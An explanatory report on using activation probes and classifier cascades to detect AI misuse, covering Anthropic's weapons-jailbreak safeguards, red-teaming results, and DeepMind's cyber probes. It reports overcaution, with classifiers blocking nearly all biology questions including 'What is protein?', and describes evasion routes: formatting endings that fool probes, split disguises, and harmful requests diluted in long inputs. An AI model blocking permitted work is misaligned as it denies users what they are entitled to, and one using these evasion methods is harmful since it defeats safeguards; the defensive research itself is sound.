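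Later comparisons have mostly favoured raw activations, often by a small margin. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes on raw activations were better at recognising whether a question is answerable. For deception in Gemma 2 27B, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports similar performance, with features slightly behind on most datasets. Features improved some scores in a setting where signals related to harm overlap with deception. For sycophancy, *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that the feature probe was less accurate but easier to interpret. Better autoencoders have made little difference so far. The design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats older autoencoders on one standard benchmark, but improves on them only marginally on the 113 tasks.

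Features needed fewer labelled examples in Templeton and colleagues' steering comparison, but Kantamneni and colleagues saw no such advantage for detection, even with as few as two training examples.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a task close to the scam case, recognising spam in emails from the energy company Enron, when spam examples were scarce. They had between 1 and 10 spam emails but plenty of harmless ones. Training on 1,750 harmless emails, instead of only as many as there were spam emails, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 and their detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by about 9 percentage points. Adding one spam email written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones.

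These averages combine different kinds of probe, so they do not show whether features or raw activations did better. They do suggest that a developer with only a handful of real cases can train a useful detector. But Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and they kept only emails the model itself classified correctly. The benefit of extra harmless emails also did not clearly carry over to spam text messages.

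### Asking the model a question first

Another way to improve a raw probe is to add a question to the text before reading the activations, which Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing. To detect violence, they append a question asking whether the passage contains violence, then train a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The monitor doesn't use the model's answer. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the question makes the model gather the relevant information from the whole passage at that token. The method requires an extra pass through the passage, but checks for several harms can share most of the computation because the question comes at the end.

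The comparison used GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about half a million features. Each method had to detect harassment and violence in passages labelled by experts, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive sentiment in film reviews. Prompted probes did best when labels were scarce. With more labels, max-pooled feature probes generally caught up, and both beat a raw probe without a question. For harassment, ten features were nearly enough when training data were plentiful. Combining the question with the features added little.

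These results favour features more than DeepMind's do, though there are reasons for caution. The raw probes read the last token or used simple pooling, so the comparison lacks the attention-pooled probes that had cut the features' win rate in the 113-task study. Feature probes trained on English passages also generalised poorly to other languages, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite with its translated prompts. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods, though they did not test this formally.

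They recommend prompted probing to developers who can spare the extra computation for each message, and feature probes to those who can't but can train an autoencoder in advance. A raw probe is reasonable for developers who can do neither.

David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, examined which part of the question produces the benefit. They used 13 benchmarks covering jailbreaks, harmless chat and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and always tested on a benchmark left out of training. Their method avoids the extra pass through the message by keeping the model's stored computations for it. The method adds 29 tokens, reads the activation, and then deletes them so that the model's answer to the user stays the same.

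Adding an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the AUC by 0.038 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.032 on Gemma 4 12B, and 0.006 on Qwen3.5 9B, which already scored well. Asking for a classification of "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked almost as well on Llama and Gemma. Adding unrelated text had no effect on Llama and helped Gemma a little. So most of the improvement comes from the request to classify, whatever the categories are.

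Naming the categories matters more at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, it raised the average detection rate on Llama from 31% to 51%, whereas the meaningless letters lowered it to about 23%. On Gemma, the rate rose from 18% to 42% with named categories and to 35% with letters. David and Fomin treat the exact sizes of these effects with caution because results at a single threshold are noisy. They did not test features, but their result raises the standard that features have to meet, since adding a short instruction takes almost no effort and improves a raw probe considerably.

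### Rakuten's personal-data filter

The clearest practical success for features comes from a vendor's own report. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a filter that Goodfire built with Rakuten. The filter looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten can remove this data before further processing. Detecting personal data is technically similar to detecting misuse, and missing a case can have serious consequences.

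For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained its detectors only on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The detectors used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model, to classify every token. On real messages, the feature probe found a larger share of the personal data than any raw probe, including attention probes. The gap was especially large for the simpler raw probes, whose performance dropped sharply from synthetic to real data. Rakuten then deployed the feature probe.

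Goodfire was surprised by this result and offers several possible reasons. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. The filter also classifies single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. Finally, the autoencoder had only 32,768 features, which may split concepts less than a larger set would. On English-only synthetic data, the raw probe did better.

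Goodfire also reports two figures that don't compare features with raw activations. The first uses the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and detection rate *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The feature probe scored 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire simply prompted it to find the personal data. This is good evidence that a small model's activations can contain information that a simple prompt fails to bring out.

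The second figure is the feature probe's cost saving over large language models that judge the text directly. It ranges from about 10 times for GPT-5 Mini to about 500 times for Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire acknowledges that raw probes offer the same saving, because it comes from using a small model.

As a more conventional alternative, Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, for the same task. DeBERTa matched the feature probe at finding each item's exact boundaries and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire's case for probes is that a company can add new ones cheaply without retraining or disturbing the existing ones, which would matter to a company with dozens of rules to enforce.

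### How a feature misses cases

Suppose activations have only two entries. The first is high when a message mentions large sums of money, and the second is high when the sender claims to be a relative in trouble. An autoencoder has learned a "scam" feature with the encoder weights (1, 0) and the constant −0.8, so its strength is ReLU(first entry − 0.8). A raw probe trained on both kinds of scam has the weights (2, 2) and the constant −2.5.

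| Message | Activation | Feature strength | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam: inheritance letter | (2.0, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| Scam: "relative" with a new phone number | (0.3, 1.8) | 0 | 0.85 |
| Harmless: notice from a bank | (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0.29 |
| Harmless: message from a real relative | (0.1, 0.6) | 0 | 0.25 |

The feature is active only on a scam, so its label looks right. But it misses the false-relative scam, and lowering the threshold can't help, because the feature's strength is exactly zero on that scam and on both harmless messages. If 70% of scams are inheritance letters and 30% come from false relatives, the feature detects 70% of scams. Its AUC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, since a tie counts as half. The raw probe separates both scams from both harmless messages at a threshold of 0.5.

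The autoencoder may have a second feature for false relatives, perhaps with the encoder list (0, 1) and the constant −1. Its strength would be 0.8 on the false relative and zero on the other messages. The concept "scam" would then be split across two features, and a detector that uses both would catch both scams.

If the autoencoder never learned the second feature, the evidence about the false relative may be only in the reconstruction error, which a feature probe doesn't use. Smith and colleagues measured this kind of loss by training a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. On familiar test data, the AUC fell by no more than about 0.002. On unfamiliar data it fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the autoencoder was trained further on chats. Bricken and colleagues found that adding the error to a feature probe's inputs closed the gap in cases where features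 had done worse.

Tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, suggest that sparse autoencoders often miss features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. On other artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 0.974 for raw probes and about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. This makes it unlikely that the gap seen in language models is just test noise.

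A feature from the 113-task study missed cases in a similar way. It detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. A scam feature with the same limitation could score very well in English tests but miss scams written in French.

Purpose-trained probes can have the same problem if their examples are too narrow. If its training data had included no false relatives, the raw probe in the example might have learned the weights (3, 0) and the constant −3.9. It would then give the inheritance letter a score of 0.89 and the false relative 0.05. The developer could fix this by adding examples of the missing scam and retraining the probe, which takes minutes. A missing feature, by contrast, may require a new autoencoder.

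Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in reply to DeepMind's post that even a perfect autoencoder, with a complete and accurate set of features, might not produce probes for a concept like harmful intent that generalise much better than ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap implies a failure to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues leave both explanations open. What counts as harmful may depend on too many of the data labellers' judgements to reduce to a few features, but it would then be surprising that the raw probe generalised so well.

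### Finding what a detector has learned

Features have been more useful for inspecting detectors and their training data. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The raw probe outperformed the features in that comparison, but its near-perfect score was partly due to the cleanup they had helped with.

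Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw and showed how an attacker could exploit it. In their synthetic prompts about biology, a feature for academic formatting, such as a required word count or an abstract, activated mostly on harmless examples. They added each of three endings with such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, producing 900 test prompts. Both the feature probe and the raw probe classified almost all of these as harmless. Endings chosen by inspecting the raw probe's largest weights, such as one thanking the model in advance, were far less effective.

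Removing the formatting feature and retraining made the feature probe worse on most of the synthetic datasets, because the formatting shortcut worked there, but made no difference on the human dataset. A developer who looked only at scores on synthetic data would have kept the shortcut.

Other methods can sometimes expose the same flaws. A punctuation feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human texts with a space. They then ran a raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same problem. Features still have the advantage of dividing a detector's evidence into separate concepts, and public collections already include descriptions of many features.

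A developer can also use features to find flaws in the data without including those features in the final detector. Smith and colleagues point out that because the flaws are in the data, an open model with a public autoencoder can reveal them even if the detector will run on a different model.

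## Screening conversations about weapons

In January 2026, Anthropic described a safeguard that uses a specially trained probe to screen every conversation for jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company already had text monitors for these jailbreaks, which were separate language models that read the conversation and judged it. They stopped most jailbreaks, but they were expensive to run and blocked some harmless requests.

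*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the text monitors. The name comes from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Claude models generated training examples of permitted and forbidden content, and Anthropic fine-tuned two classifiers on them, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer.

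According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million. Many of these extra refusals were presumably to students and scientists.

### Reusing the model's own activations

A text monitor repeats much of the computation the main model has already done on the same text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), tested how much of this repetition a developer can avoid. They used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and classified only prompts, which contain most of the tokens a service processes. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information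 about biological weapons.

They tried three kinds of linear probe. One used the average activation over the whole prompt. Another scored every token and kept a moving average of the scores. The third read the activation after an added question about whether the prompt was harmful, much like Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and reused the earlier layers unchanged.

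The moving average at token *t* depends on the current score *s* and the previous average:

averageₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · averageₜ₋₁

The detector uses the highest value this average reaches anywhere in the prompt. If a 2,000-token prompt contains a dangerous passage of 20 tokens, the passage counts for only 1% of a plain average, so harmless text can easily mask it. Three consecutive scores of 1 after a run of zeros raise the moving average to 0.875.

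The comparison used ordinary text monitors of several sizes. Compute requirements are expressed as shares of the main model's computation. Some of these figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential.

| Detector | Extra computation | Text monitor with similar performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
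| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | The one costing 25% |

Performance here means the detection rate averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with more weight on the lower rates, which matter most in a product.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then combined detectors in a cascade, in which a cheap detector checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate, costlier one. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the cost is approximately

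total cost = cost of cheap detector + *f* × cost of expensive detector

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the cheap detector passes on. With a probe that costs 0.1% of the expensive detector and passes on 5% of prompts, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the expensive detector on everything. In the tests, the best cascades cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some did slightly better than the expensive detector alone, because the two detectors made different mistakes and the cheap one removed more false alarms than real cases.

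These results don't show how well the probes would work against someone trying to defeat them. The test set included about 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers, but those people knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe depends on the same model that the attacker is manipulating.

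### Judging the answer together with the conversation

Meanwhile, further testing had exposed a weakness in the original pair of classifiers. They judged the prompt and the answer separately, so an attacker could sometimes disguise both so that neither looked dangerous alone. Such disguises can also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference suggests that determined attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

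The remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It evaluates the prompt first, then each new batch of tokens in context as the model writes. An answer that uses innocent words for dangerous things is easier to recognise alongside the request that gave those words their hidden meanings.

The exchange classifier needed a larger language model to process the answers, so it used 50% more compute than the original pair. This strengthened the case for a probe, which needs little compute.

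### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. At each token *t*, they concatenated the activations from all the layers into one vector, *hₜ*. The probe computes a logit, zₜ = w · hₜ + b, and a sigmoid converts it to a score, so positive logits correspond to scores above 0.5. The smoothing and the loss both use the logit.

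A detector that acts while the model is writing can't afford to react to every token that looks suspicious. During training, the researchers therefore replaced each logit with its average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −2, the average over the 16-token window is about −1.4 and the probe does not flag the exchange. Sixteen logits of 2 in a row average 2, which is more suspicious. Shorter and much longer windows both worked less well. In deployment, the probe uses a moving average like the one in the 2025 study, because this method requires storing only one number between tokens.

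The training labels also cause a problem because they apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless discussion of fermentation before one turns to weapons and the other to beer. The first would be labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless", so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

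To avoid this, the researchers used a softmax-weighted loss, which gives most weight to the tokens where the probe's logit is highest:

loss = Σₜ vₜ · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ))

vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Both sums run from the 16th token to the last. The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty on a predicted probability *p*, which equals −ln(*p*) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. The weights *v* add up to 1, and the constant τ controls how unequal they are. When τ is near zero, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest logit. When τ is very large, all tokens get nearly equal weight. The researchers used τ = 1.

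A simplified exchange with only three positions shows the effect:

| Position | Smoothed logit | Weight | Penalty if harmful | Penalty if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −3 | 0.006 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle | −1 | 0.047 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| End | 2 | 0.946 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| **Plain average** | | | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| **Weighted loss** | | | 0.20 | 2.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe did well to score the innocent opening low and the end high. The weighted loss is small, though a plain average would penalise the low opening scores heavily. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is more than twice the plain average. The larger penalty is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer when the probe is in use.

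### How the probe compared with text monitors

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set every detector to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe missed about 1.4% of the weapons attempts. It did better than a very small text monitor and almost as well as a monitor fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting, and using fewer layers each made the probe worse.

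The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text monitor did. A threshold chosen on general conversation can hide this problem, since most chatbot users don't ask about toxicology. The test also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about long agentic sessions, which need other probe designs.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

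Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku monitor caught more attacks than either detector alone. It also beat a combination of two text monitors, even though the second text monitor takes far more compute to run than a probe. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku monitor's than the two text monitors' scores were with each other, so the probe was more likely to catch attacks the Haiku monitor missed. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the test set, which somewhat inflates the results for all the combinations.

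### The cascade and the combined score

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses that model's activations. It works in three steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the same exchange.
3. The system combines the two logits and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

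The formula for the combined logit is

final = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · text monitor

Suppose the system blocks any exchange that scores above zero. An exchange with a probe logit of 3 and a text monitor logit of −2 scores 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75, so the system blocks it, although the text monitor alone would have let it through. With a probe logit of 1 instead, the score is −0.35 and the model can continue. Besides filtering exchanges before they reach the text monitor, the probe therefore contributes slightly more than half the weight in the final decision.

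An earlier version of the cascade had no probe. It used a text monitor about a third the size of the Haiku monitor to check all traffic and sent roughly 10% of it to the Haiku monitor. That took about 43% of the compute needed to run the Haiku monitor on everything (0.33 + 0.10), and the smaller monitor accounted for 77% of that compute. The version with the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku monitor. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the total is about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of what the earlier version used.

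### An example with ten million exchanges

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 950 of the harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones.

Suppose a text monitor then checks only the flagged exchanges, with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. For simplicity, we assume it makes the final decision on its own.

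| | Exchanges processed | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10,000,000 | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Text monitor alone | 10,000,000 | 950 | About 50,000 | 1.9% |
| Probe, then text monitor | 10,000,000 by the probe, about 101,000 by the monitor | About 900 | About 500 | 64% |

The cascade uses the expensive monitor on about 1% of traffic and produces a hundredth as many false alarms as that monitor does alone. However, it misses about 50 more cases than either detector does alone.

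This calculation assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated, which is its weak point. The harmless exchanges that reach the text monitor are those the probe has already flagged as resembling weapons work, such as questions from virologists, so the monitor will probably misclassify them more often than average. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 0.5%, there would be 5,000 false alarms and precision would fall to about 15%. The weak correlation between the probe's scores and the text monitor's is important for this reason.

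The real system refused 0.05% of exchanges, which would be 5,000 out of 10 million. If only 1,000 of those 10 million were harmful, at least 4,000 of the refusals, or 80%, would fall on harmless exchanges. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true share of harmful exchanges, and the company may not know it precisely either.

### What the attackers achieved

Average detection rates are a poor guide to security, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore paid people to attack their systems, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many dangerous questions.

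Anthropic explains the focus on universal jailbreaks in its February 2026 Risk Report. It expects that a non-expert trying to build a biological weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. If a safeguard missed 10% of harmful requests at random, even three requests in a row would all get through only once in a thousand attempts. Those odds don't apply to a universal jailbreak, because a strategy that works once will probably work again.

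Each attacker had to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded the answers against lists of points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues' grading instructions also cover technical depth and concrete steps. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points as the unprotected model's. The score measures how much relevant detail the attacker obtained, but not whether the answers would work in a laboratory. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

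| System | Computation, relative to the original pair | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of text monitors | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text monitors | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No strategy succeeded on all eight questions, whereas four had against the original pair and one had against the exchange classifier.

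The version with the probe has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, about 0.005 per thousand queries, but the counts are too small to establish that it is more secure. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of two text monitors, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be almost half. Even at the original pair's vulnerability rate, that chance would be about 12%. These estimates assume that successes are independent.

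The conditions also changed between tests. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions and raised the maximum reward for the two cascades, and they gave attackers practice questions with grading lists. The systems protected different Claude models. The reduction in computation is much better established than any gain in security over the earlier cascade.

### Which figures belong to which system

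Published summaries of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, give different results because they describe different systems. The abstract on the conference's poster page gives figures for the cascade of two text monitors: a 5.4-fold saving in compute, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 attack queries. The final version in the conference proceedings gives figures for the cascade with the probe: a 40-fold saving in compute and a refusal rate of 0.05%.

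Both reductions are relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any system in the table. A newer text monitor and a more efficient pipeline alone cut computation about threefold. Adding a smaller text monitor in front raised the reduction to 5.4-fold, and replacing that smaller monitor with a probe cut computation a further eightfold. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

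Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the first paper. In the 2026 comparison, the researchers' own version of the original pair refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the probe was added. The cascade with the probe refused slightly more than the one without it, though differences this small may reflect different traffic.

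### What protects live Claude models

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard runs on real traffic but cannot block anything. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system with the probe scored exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers counted those it would have refused. Anthropic's summary calls this a month of "deployment", which readers could take to mean that the probe was already blocking users.

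Anthropic has used classifiers that block users since May 2025, when it described its first live safeguards against weapons-related requests. According to its Risk Report, by February 2026 safeguards based on Constitutional Classifiers protected Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but not less capable models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had repeatedly changed the safeguards to make them cheaper to run and more robust, usually after offering rewards for attacks on the new version.

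Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, states that blocking classifiers for chemical and biological misuse run on all the company's recent frontier models. For Fable 5, Anthropic added broader classifiers that detect any biology or chemistry topic. When one of these fires in the Claude apps, a less capable Opus model answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, states that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards.

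It is less certain that the current system includes a probe. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled out its current, much cheaper filtering system earlier that year, which is consistent with the cascade that includes the probe. But Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 describes the classifiers as "separate AI systems", which fits a text monitor better than a probe. The public evidence establishes that classifiers protect live models and that a probe performed well in a shadow deployment. A live probe is likely, but the evidence doesn't show which models have one.

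### Remaining weaknesses

In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared attacks from an automated red-teaming system with the best human submissions to its reward programmes. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of its live biology classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. The automated system won 23 and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the reward programmes had run for weeks or months. These results rank the attacks against each other but give no absolute success rate. Still, they mean that the hours people spend trying to break a classifier are no longer a good guide to what an attacker with a strong AI system could do.

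Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the reward programme had already found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text monitors, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic reported in February that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against its live guards since May 2025, but that fixing the ones it had learned of privately took longer than it had hoped.

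It is still unclear whether the probe makes attacks harder. Anthropic argues that an attacker can trick a model's output more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, and the low correlation between the probe and the text monitor supports using both. But the red-teaming tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how hard the probe alone is to evade. This matters because the text monitor never evaluates an exchange that the probe lets through.

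The classifiers also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model. In August, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them, because the same request can come from someone developing a vaccine or a weapon. A better detector can't fully distinguish between these people if the difference is what they plan to do with the answer. Anthropic gives some vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions, but someone could steal or misuse that access.

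Finally, a classifier offers no protection when it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in screening, involving no jailbreak, that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Cunningham and colleagues had similarly found in their own tests that faults in the surrounding software sometimes let harmful requests through, however good the classifier was.

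## Telling attack from defence in cybersecurity use

Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but an equally broad block on cybersecurity would make a coding assistant far less useful. Programmers routinely ask models to look for flaws in code, and attackers ask for the same thing. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, AI can help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities and detect intrusions, but the same capabilities can help criminals steal credentials and exploit vulnerabilities.

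*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) treats writing a patch as always harmless, and spreading a worm or stealing credentials as always harmful. Scanning a network or testing its defences is harmful only if the purpose is malicious. A security consultant working for a bank and a thief trying to break into it might type the same commands.

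The harm may also appear in only one step of a long session. Many people now use models as agents, which work through a task by running commands and using other tools. In one simulated session from Alfano and colleagues, a user asks an agent to help retire a billing system. The user first asks it to check which servers it can reach and list what they hold. After several harmless tool calls, the user asks it to overwrite the ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover the original.

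Finally, agents produce a lot of text, and each token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a detector checks every token and wrongly fires on one in a million, independently of the others. It would flag about 2% of harmless sessions with 19,000 tokens, roughly the median length in Alfano and colleagues' test set, but 63% of those with a million tokens. In practice, scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

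### Why probes fail on long inputs

Google DeepMind had trouble with long inputs when it built cyber probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained these probes on activations from one middle layer and used them to judge users' inputs, not the model's answers. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, but most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations. The activations for long inputs do not fit in the processors' memory, and working around this made training 22 times as expensive.

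The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99% of the attacks that the team hid in long inputs. In each attack, whole repositories of ordinary code surrounded a harmful request and diluted its effect on the average.

Attention pooling, which had helped raw probes in the 113-task comparison with features, should cope better because the probe learns which tokens matter. A small network first turns the activation at token *j* into another list, yⱼ. The probe then uses two learned lists, *q* and *v*:

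score = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

The list *q* determines how much weight a token gets, and *v* determines what the token contributes to the score. Each pair of *q* and *v* is called a head, and the full probe adds the scores of several heads.

But the weights only postpone the problem. Suppose that v · y is 4 at each token of a 20-token attack and −2 at every harmless token, while q · y is 5 for the attack and 0 elsewhere. Each attack token then gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the score is about 2.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the harmless tokens together outweigh the attack by about 300 to 1, and the score falls to −2.0. The real attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs. (One passage in the paper blames attention pooling for too many false alarms on long inputs, but the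 results show the opposite error.)

Taking a maximum avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe of this kind, the moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study. It caught 98% of long attacks but also flagged 14% of long harmless inputs and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

### Pooling over short windows

The team's first new design, MultiMax, takes the highest value for each head *h* and adds these up:

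score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

With a single head, the attack in the example scores 4 whatever the length of the prompt, but so does any prompt with one harmless token that happens to reach 4. A probe trained with this rule missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged about 8% of long harmless inputs. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of those harmless inputs.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests requires the evidence to persist for several tokens. It applies attention pooling within each window of 10 consecutive tokens, then takes the maximum over all windows. For one head, the calculation is

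meanₜ = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ), with *j* running from t − 9 to t

score = maxₜ meanₜ

A window inside the attack still scores 4. A window with one stray value of 4 and nine equally weighted values of −2 scores −1.4. The window has much the same purpose as the 16-token average in Anthropic's weapons probe. The selected probe was trained without long inputs, but it missed only 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs.

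### Results for each kind of input

Kramár and colleagues tested every detector on nine kinds of input, each different in some way from the data used to train the probes and set their thresholds. The table gives false positive rates for harmless inputs and miss rates for attacks. "Gemini 2.5 Flash" is a text monitor made by prompting that model to look for cyber attacks.

| Kind of input | Linear, plain average | Linear, moving average | Attention | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
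|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Short coding prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
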